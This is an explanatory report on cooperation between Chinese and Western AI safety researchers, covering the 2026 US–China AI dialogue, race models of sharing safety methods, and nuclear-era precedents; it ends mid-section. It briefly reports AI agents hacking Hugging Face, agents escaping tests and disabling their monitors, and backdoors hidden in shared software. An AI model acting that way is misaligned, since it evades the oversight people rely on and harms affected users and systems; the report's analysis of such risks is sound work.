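# Cooperation on AI safety between Chinese and Western researchers and companies, and what stands in its way

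## Who might cooperate, on what, and how the two governments stand

AI safety research is technical work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Universities, companies and government institutes do this work in both China and the West, which here means the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Some Chinese and Western researchers publish together, meet and sign joint statements, while their governments compete over AI.

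The usual argument for cooperation is that harm from AI crosses borders. In July 2026, for example, some 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers all over the world share open-source AI. The US and China make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Neither government can therefore remove the danger by controlling only its own companies. The usual argument against cooperation is that a rival may use it to learn about more than safety.

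### The research, and the words for doing it together

Much of the work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, researchers might ask a model how to make a nerve agent, then have chemists judge whether its answers would help a novice. Other researchers try to make models robust to misuse, for instance by training a model to keep refusing that request when the user presents it as a scene in a novel. Verification is a newer field that develops ways for outsiders to check developers' claims. If a company says it trained a model with no more than a certain amount of computing power, a verifier would want to confirm this without seeing the model itself.

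Safety work can also make a model more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. This method made models both better behaved and more useful. Such a side effect is called a capability spillover, and it is one reason officials are wary of sharing even work labeled as safety research.

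*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them separately. The paper's example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed a shared intent to guide AI toward good uses, without any joint effort to act on it. In collaboration, the parties pursue shared goals jointly. The paper's example is a joint testing exercise by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.

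Bucknall and colleagues concede that scholars do not agree on what the three words mean, but the distinction is useful because a minister can sign a statement in an afternoon, while a joint test requires somebody to hand over access, methods or results. Neither example includes China, which did not sign the Seoul statement. China did coordinate in this sense when it signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments recognized that many AI risks are international and called for cooperation on them.

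### The institutions

Universities can cooperate most easily, since academics publish most of what they find. Tsinghua University in Beijing, Oxford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Mila institute in Montreal all have people working on AI safety or its international aspects. A researcher may want a foreign co-author simply because that person knows the subject. Governments, funders and universities limit this cooperation through research security rules, which are meant to keep sensitive knowledge from foreign rivals.

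The companies that matter most are the frontier labs, which train some of the most capable current models. In the US these include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (headquartered in London), and in China DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Most American labs keep their best models closed. Chinese companies have more often released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and this has gained them users in American firms. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their products in China and want the US to keep its lead, but they also call for cooperation with China on safety, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes.

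Corporate ties were once much closer. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. In 2015, a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train far deeper neural networks and that the whole field adopted. But this was cooperation on capabilities, and it happened before the two governments saw AI as a strategic technology as they do now.

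State-backed safety institutes test models and advise governments. The UK founded the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute; the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that both builds and tests models, does some of China's technical work.

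Some small organizations specialize in connecting Chinese and Western experts. Concordia AI, in Beijing, reports in English on Chinese safety research and policy and brings Chinese experts together with foreign ones. The Safe AI Forum, a Western nonprofit, helps run the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China and the West draft consensus statements. Two of the Bucknall paper's 22 authors work at the Safe AI Forum. None of the 22 gives a Chinese affiliation, so the paper's account of what rivals could safely share is a Western one.

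The International Dialogues are Track II talks, held between experts who do not formally represent their governments. (Track I is official diplomacy.) Participants can try out ideas that a diplomat could not put forward without committing a ministry, and they carry back what they hear. However, they cannot make binding commitments on anyone's behalf.

### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2023 summit was the first between the US and China to cover AI. In May 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for a dialogue on AI, with further rounds planned. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues, who record these steps, judged cooperation between the governments "much more limited" than in industry or academia.

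When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed an official AI dialogue but, according to Lim and Kok, did not formalize it. Relations over AI then worsened. In early September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) without the owners' permission. China called the charge groundless.

On September 20 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the two countries now had a dialogue on AI, and that the US had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported that he hoped for protocols on runaway agents and non-state actors, and expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. China's commerce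 ministry confirmed that a first AI dialogue had taken place as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry called it the first because it counted only talks in the trade channel, which excludes the earlier ones in Geneva. Officials who mainly handle tariffs are therefore now also discussing AI safety.

Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at their Washington summit a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House put the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for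 AI as a whole, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

Almost all the practical details were still undecided. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two sides would take up specifics in November. The commentary, which appeared in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what the account thought they needed to settle: what counts as a major risk, which model behavior amounts to a serious loss of control, which incidents a country must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it does not. Without answers to these questions, a channel only gives the two governments a way to call each other, and even that may not work in a crisis. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not get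 through to their Chinese counterparts.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua, is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not need strategic trust first; both sides only have to admit that they share vulnerabilities. This seems right, and it explains why the two governments could agree on a channel in the same month as the distillation charges. It also means the agreement is little evidence that they are ready for anything that does need trust.

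Bessent raised expectations for the Shenzhen meeting in a speech on November 10. He said it would advance the dialogue and that the US expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Pre-release testing is the only item here that falls squarely within AI safety research.

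The November 19 meeting in Shenzhen produced something narrower. According to the Xinhua account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The next day Bessent announced a more definite result. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained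 how the pledge would work. The pledge extends the 2024 nuclear understanding to other weapons, but the coordination is minimal because each side promises only to restrain itself and has no way to check that the other does.

It is unconfirmed whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks after the trip mentions one. On November 24, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave the next dialogue as due that month. When a reporter asked in October when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry's spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). The lack of reports is weak evidence that no November session took place, because the commerce ministry gave the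 New York session little more than a sentence in a trade briefing, and officials could have held a short meeting alongside the Shenzhen summit with as little publicity. The only confirmed session in 2026 is therefore the one in New York. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments also want different things. Trump has argued that regulating AI would let China overtake the US, and he rejected global regulation as Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Beijing favors international governance but objects to measures that would stop Chinese companies from catching up, above all American limits on the sale of advanced chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those limits again, including for chips in overseas data centers where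 Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent saw no contradiction between the military agreement and the race, but officials in Beijing may well think that chip controls contradict safety talks.

### What this leaves to researchers and companies

The September texts leave nearly all the technical substance to researchers. They provide for an exchange of views and an incident channel, but not for joint research. Deciding what counts as a serious loss of control requires defining it in terms that a test can detect, and the people able to write such a definition work in universities, safety institutes and labs.

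The arrangement does not include companies, which Lim and Kok count as a gap. The gap is serious because a developer will usually be the first to know when its AI agent escapes from a test, so Washington usually cannot warn Beijing until the company reports the escape. Bessent told CNBC in September that the labs must answer for their own conduct and can slow development at any time, Now Finance reported. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thought the alert system would be easy to achieve but expected companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage.

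Abiri argues in Caixin that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. In the meantime, researchers can compare testing methods as far as the law and their employers allow, and official talks may help them even when the talks produce little. Before the Washington summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement, and could "create political space" just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. The two leaders have now done roughly that. Scientists who want to work with the other side can point to it, though it doesn't change the rules on what they may share.

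## Theory: when sharing safety research with a rival reduces risk

The case for sharing safety research with a rival starts from the claim that an accident with a powerful AI system in one country can harm people in another. Each country therefore gains if the other's labs have safety methods, however little the two trust each other, and a lab that shares a method can still use it. For similar reasons, the US in the early 1960s gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices to prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation, an example that Bucknall and colleagues cite.

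### Testing the premises

Some accidents harm other countries, while others harm only the country where they happen. The influenza epidemic of 1977–78 was probably an accident that crossed borders, since genetic sequencing suggests that the virus came from a research laboratory (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) gives an example of the domestic kind. When the US military moved quickly from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people but did Germany no harm.

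Some AI failures can cause harm across borders, as when an agent escapes from a test and spreads across the internet, or when criminals abroad download and alter an open-weight model. Other failures stay local, as when a hospital system misreads scans, and a foreign rival gains nothing in safety by helping to fix them. The argument for sharing is therefore much stronger for loss of control and large-scale misuse than for AI harm in general.

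Safety methods are what economists call nonrival goods, meaning that one lab's use of a method leaves no less of it for others. But the inventor can still lose by sharing. If the method also makes models more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, the inventor gives up part of a commercial lead. Even a method that only improves safety can be worth keeping, because a lab that can easily avoid disasters can move faster than one that can't. A leading lab may still be right to share, but it gives up some of its lead to reduce the danger, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the lab minds losing.

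The rival also has to use the method. A lab that fears falling behind may skip it, because applying it may take computing power and staff away from capability work. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), building advanced AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so the least careful developers may get there first. According to the article, a race would also promote secrecy and make it much harder for the US and China to cooperate on safety research. If so, labs will share the least safety research during a race, when accidents are most likely.

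A government could instead keep the method at home and help its own careful developers win, for example with subsidies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds, in a race model, that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably promote safety when those developers are only a little more careful than their competitors.

### What else the rival could gain

A project that makes a rival safer can also benefit it in other ways. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks for a country whose researchers work with those of a rival.

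Joint safety research may also advance AI capabilities worldwide. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. This helps evaluators test the most a model can do, but it is equally useful to anyone who wants a better model, and some developers have added the phrase to their products' standing instructions. Bucknall and colleagues note that a spillover this large may be a reason not to do the research at all, even without a partner.

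The work may also advance the rival's abilities in particular. This worries whichever side is ahead, since the other can learn from the people, data and machines it gains access to. A joint project may also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate what an AI hacker could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know where that infrastructure is weak, and few governments would tell a rival. Finally, a partner may use the project for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will later run.

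Bucknall and colleagues apply these risks to four areas: verification, protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared computers and research software) and evaluation. They rate the areas as follows:

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
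| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation because writing one mostly means agreeing on what both sides already know. For example, the US and China need a common definition of an AI incident for their new channel, and they can write one without giving each other access to models or data centers. The danger is more political than technical, because governments and companies have used international standards to favor their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues give a Chinese example, though they call such conduct the exception.

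Verification does nearly as well. It only confirms a claim the developer has already made and need not reveal anything new about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft observe their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data center might still learn how the owner protects it, and a partner might build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find bugs would make such a flaw harder to hide.

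Evaluations are harder to share because a good test of a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. If a test scores a model's progress toward a working cyberattack, a developer can use the score to train a model to get better at such attacks. Tests for chemical or biological weapons draw on knowledge that states guard, but tests for false or biased answers do not. Sharing infrastructure poses a simpler problem, because chips that two countries buy for safety research can be used to train any model.

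Bucknall and colleagues rated each area by expert judgment, without counting leaks or comparing past projects, and they say their lists of risks and areas are incomplete. Some ratings also assume that partners stay away from the sensitive parts of an area. For example, the risk that work on protocols exposes secrets is rated "minimal" partly because partners could avoid topics that touch on national security. Avoiding those topics makes sense for a first project, but it rules out some of the most important work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The paper also leaves the benefits of each area for later research, so a low risk rating may only mean that a project would give the other side little it doesn't already have.

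The list omits the possibility that the method works as intended and the rival then takes more chances. That worry comes from mathematical models of technology races. Robert Trager of Oxford, who co-wrote the Bucknall paper, also helped write several of the models.

### Enmity and information in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing.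 At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice.

When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the equilibrium level of safety for *n* teams is *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, safety is one half and the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and removes the risk. When every team knows every team's capability, the same change lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. Less enmity never makes the outcome worse in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce it. Sharing might therefore help even if the rival never uses the method, as long as it makes the two sides mind each other's success less. Whether it does so depends on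 politics, which the model does not cover.

In the same model, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. Sharing safety research can therefore add risk, because it tends to reveal what a lab's systems can do. For example, if a lab publishes a method for stopping agents from switching off their monitors, its rivals can guess that it has agents able to try.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect of such knowledge depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead determines who wins. In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, whereas in theirs the weaker side sometimes wins by luck. If a small lead nearly guarantees victory, two rivals who learn that they are level will both cut corners, so secrecy is safer. If luck plays a larger part, openness is safer, because it stops a state that wrongly believes it is behind from taking risks to catch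 up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate such a gamble with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the US had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their model, so it is weak evidence for the model, but it does show that ignorance of a rival's strength can make a race worse.

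In another version of the model, the loser of the race can cause a disaster too. This fits AI, since a lab in second place still trains and tests dangerous systems. Each side then invests less in safety, because its own care protects it less when the other side may cause the disaster anyway. This version supports the premise that an accident on one side harms the other, and it also predicts that each side will do too little to prevent one.

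### Safer methods and faster labs

Neither model includes a variable for better safety methods, but one by Stafford and colleagues does. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a technology that could harm both. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time, and a state that reaches the highest level can deploy without danger. Waiting is therefore safer, but it may let the other side win. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1.

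Stafford and colleagues then vary the chance that deploying the most powerful version causes a disaster. In an example with low enmity (*e* = 0.3), when this chance is above about 20%, the state that is behind does not deploy, and the leader waits as well. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety advance that lowers the chance from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes the race as a whole more dangerous, even though each deployment is safer. This is called risk compensation, where people take more risk when an activity becomes safer.

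If the chance keeps falling, the overall danger eventually falls too, because states that already deploy at full power cannot respond by taking more risk. For the same reason, sharing is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, who take the greatest risks with or without the new method. Rivals on better terms are more willing to share, but they are also the ones that a small safety advance could make less cautious.

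Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that it may sometimes be better to hold back a safety result until the research can reduce the danger substantially. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful version of a technology safe, so that states choose it over a riskier one. However, the model concerns states and weapons, and its players can choose from only a few levels of capability. Having so few options probably makes the switch from caution to recklessness sharper than it would be for a lab that can adjust its plans gradually.

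Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes an interactive version of a related model by Trager, Stafford and others, in which firms trade safety against performance. The post opens with a scenario in which everyone learns of a safety breakthrough, but AI systems are just as risky some years later because competing firms used it to build more powerful ones. In the model, risk ends up higher than before only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions restrictive and thinks the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It adds that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety device without eliminating it, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets.

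The post also identifies a condition under which firms cannot trade away the safety gain for performance. If more performance is already prohibitively expensive for them, a safety method can only make them safer. A Chinese lab that cannot get enough advanced chips is less able than a well-supplied American lab to use a safety method to move faster. American chip controls, which Beijing regards as hostile, might therefore make it somewhat safer to share safety methods with Chinese labs, though no one seems to have tested this.

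Helping a rival catch up can reduce the shared danger. When enmity is high and the trailing state has a fair chance of winning with its current capability, it takes more risks, and it becomes more careful once it draws level. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too far behind to have much chance, catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result to decide whom to help, and suggest reducing enmity instead. Still, the result means that a leak of capability from a joint project could hurt the leading country but make everyone safer, a possibility policymakers miss if they count every gain to the rival as a drawback of sharing.

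### How much of the gain survives

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a rival lab's risk of causing a disaster is 2% per unit of speed. At speed 5, its risk is 10%. A shared safety method then halves the risk per unit to 1%. If the lab stays at speed 5, its risk falls to 5%. If it speeds up to 8, its risk is 8%, still lower than before. At speed 10 the risk is 10% again, and above that speed sharing has increased the risk.

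The lab that invented the method may also speed up to stay ahead. Suppose it was already using the method at speed 5, with a risk of 5%, and that accidents at the two labs are independent. Before sharing, the chance that at least one lab causes a disaster is 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). If only the rival speeds up to 8, the chance falls to 12.6%. If both do, it rises to 15.4%, slightly worse than before sharing, even though neither lab is near speed 10. If both labs speed up by the same amount, the break-even speed is about 7.5.

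Theory is little help in estimating the size of the response, but there is now one attempt to calculate it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The starting numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

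In Gan's model a lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. The threshold is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers earlier rewards. *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. Discounting counts *N* times over because each lab bears only one *N*th of the danger that its own speed adds. With Gan's numbers the threshold is 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three labs, nobody could gain on anybody else, and the threshold would be only *r*, or 0.25%.

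In this model, a better safety method makes labs move faster because another month of delay then removes less danger. If safety research became 25% more productive at every lab and their speed stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. In the made-up example, this would correspond to both labs running at a speed of roughly 5.8, and sharing would still lower the combined risk from 14.5% to about 11%.

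These numbers depend on a scenario and should not count as estimates, because Gan assumed several of them and fitted others so that racing labs would behave as the scenario requires. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, so applying it to China means assuming that a Chinese and an American lab would race as two American ones do. The mechanism still applies to China, as does the result that a plausible version of it leaves most of the benefit intact.

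In the model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety research from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 54%, whereas a speed limit shared by all labs lowers it to 6%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit.

Safety research can encourage firms to race or to hold back, depending on what it improves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while the level of capability that is safe rises over time. Danger begins only when the leading firm passes that threshold. The firms race if passing it is not very dangerous, but are more inclined to hold back if it rises quickly, presumably because safety then catches up sooner. A method that makes passing the threshold less dangerous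 could therefore encourage racing, while one that extends what labs can build safely could encourage patience, though many real methods would do some of both.

Sharing findings about danger should affect a race differently from sharing methods that reduce the danger. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, when the states regard a disaster as worse, and a state takes more care when its rival does. If Chinese and American labs exchanged evidence that a type of agent escapes human control, both would have a reason to slow down. One drawback is that the evidence may reveal who has built such an agent.

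Research on verification has a similar advantage. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the other will give up first. Research that let Chinese and American labs confirm each other's restraint would address this problem directly without making fast development any safer. Bucknall and colleagues favor verification because a rival would learn little from it. The race models give reason to think it would also do more good than most kinds of safety research, but only if both sides want to stop.

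### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most useful thing to know about a lab is what limits its speed. If it has delayed releases over safety concerns, a safety method that resolves them will probably speed it up, and its records of delayed models would show by how much. If it is limited by shortages of chips, money or staff instead, the method should barely affect its speed. Companies rarely publish records of delays, but an auditor could collect them without seeing the models.

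Researchers could also compare labs before and after they adopt a method from outside, looking at how much computing power they put into capability research, how long they test a model before release, and how strong a model they are willing to release. Because the whole field is speeding up anyway, labs that learned of the method at the same time but did not use it would serve as a comparison. Spillover makes the results harder to interpret, because a lab that moves faster after adopting reinforcement learning from human feedback may be responding to a safer model or to a more useful one.

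Researchers can more easily check whether the rival uses a shared method at all, at least for China's open-weight models, because anyone can download successive versions and test whether they have become harder to misuse. These tests do not measure how many accidents happen in use, so researchers would need incident reports from both countries to find that out.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race and varied how large the risk to themselves could become. Falling behind drove unsafe choices more than the level of risk or the players' own taste for risk did. If managers of real labs behave the same way, a rival's lead will tempt them to speed up more than a safer method will. A more direct test of sharing would give both players a safety method halfway through the race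 and record how many switch to the faster, unsafe option.

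## Precedents: how nuclear rivals shared safety technology

Twenty years after the US helped the Soviet Union guard against unauthorized nuclear detonation, it refused China the same help. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies decisions like these in *Keep your enemies safer* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2024). To explain why some transfers succeeded and others failed, Ding compares cases in which the US had a nuclear safety or security technology to share and a reason to want the other country to have it. The cases include American dealings with the Soviet Union, with Russia after 1991 and with China.

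Ding argues that whether rivals share safety technology depends on the technology as well as the politics. A rival can build a simple device from a description, but a complex one requires scientists from both sides to work together for a long time. That takes a good deal of trust, because each side may expose secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on Ding's study to ask whether rivals could share AI safety methods, including proposed "Permissive Action Links for AI".

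### Permissive action links

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. It protects against thieves, terrorists and officers acting without orders.

Bucknall and colleagues say the US could share basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union because both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. An early PAL was essentially a combination lock on the circuit that arms the weapon. Knowing how it worked did not give a Soviet engineer the codes or explain how an American warhead produces its explosion. Later PALs sit deep inside the warhead, so fully explaining one would reveal part of the warhead's design.

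China asked the United States for permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, in the early 1980s. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes the request in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and brought the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. That reading is strange, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

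Legal caution seems to have been enough to stop a transfer that was technically easy. China was by then a partner against the Soviet Union, so hostility does not explain the refusal. Complexity does not explain it well either, since Washington could have given China the same simple description it had given Moscow. The refusal may only have delayed China, because Los Alamos scientists suspected by 1994 that Russia had helped the Chinese with PALs.

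### The Joint Verification Experiment

A description was enough to share the technology of permissive action links (PALs), but the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 required American and Soviet weapons scientists to work at each other's test sites.

In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1987 it had still not come into force, because Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all held that the US could not tell from a distance whether a Soviet test was over the limit. The US therefore wanted to use Corrtex, a method that measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. The two sides could not agree on the method in September 1987, but that December they agreed to a trial, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each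 side would set off an explosion of 100 to 150 kilotons, and the other would measure it with its own equipment.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988. Seven Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room, where Hecker worried about what a failed bomb would do to the American deterrent, according to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*. The test cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring equipment. For the second explosion, in September near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, the Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own rig and drill a hole to their own standards (Los Angeles Times, *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

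Each side learned how large the other's explosion was without learning how the bomb worked. The results helped negotiators settle the rules for checking compliance, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes a participant who considered the experiment the key to all later collaboration between the two countries' weapons scientists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US paid for a much larger program in which American laboratories helped their Russian counterparts secure nuclear weapons and materials.

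The experiment is a good precedent for research on AI verification. But by 1988 the two governments already had a treaty, and the scientists only had to remove a technical obstacle to it. The US and China have no such treaty on AI.

### The exchanges with Chinese weapons laboratories

American and Chinese nuclear scientists had visited each other's institutions since the 1970s. In July 1994 the State Department asked for a formal program between the three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and their Chinese counterparts. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads.

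Nancy Prindle, who managed Sandia's part in the exchanges, describes their rules in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). A group from six US government bodies oversaw the exchanges, but officials did not take part in them. Both sides contributed, and the US sent no money to China. The program began with arms control and nonproliferation, and other subjects needed case-by-case approval.

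Its largest project, in mid-1998, was a demonstration near Beijing of how to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, the material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. The project didn't require anyone to discuss weapons, but China turned down others that might have revealed secrets. When the Americans proposed comparing seismic signals from mining blasts, the institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined, because the data might have helped outsiders work out how large those tests were.

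Hecker had also wanted to work on the safety of the weapons themselves. He and his colleagues believed that China relied on careful handling because its warheads were not safe by design. They doubted that the warheads were "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at any one point would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. The Chinese were also interested in working on this. But one-point safety depends on how the parts of a warhead fit together, so it is far harder than a lock to discuss without revealing the design.

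The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and safeguards. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the nuclear and missile programs of Pakistan and North Korea. Because of the restrictions, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists. This partly supports Ding, since help with a complex technology never began. But the working relationship that Ding considers necessary had started to form before officials cut it back. Distrust between the governments may explain both why the relationship did not develop further and why the help never began. Hecker campaigned for the program, so he is not a neutral source on who damaged it.

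The officials had reason to be careful. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, and carried one out that same week without telling the visitors. Hecker now cites a history in which the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang found that this test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, of the kind that later let China put several on one missile. A July 1996 test did demonstrate an explosive that is harder to set off by accident. The same series of tests made China's weapons both safer and more capable, and a visitor could not have told which purpose each test served.

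### How the exchanges ended

In 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, began investigating whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. That October it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA a Chinese document with design information on the W-88, an advanced American warhead.

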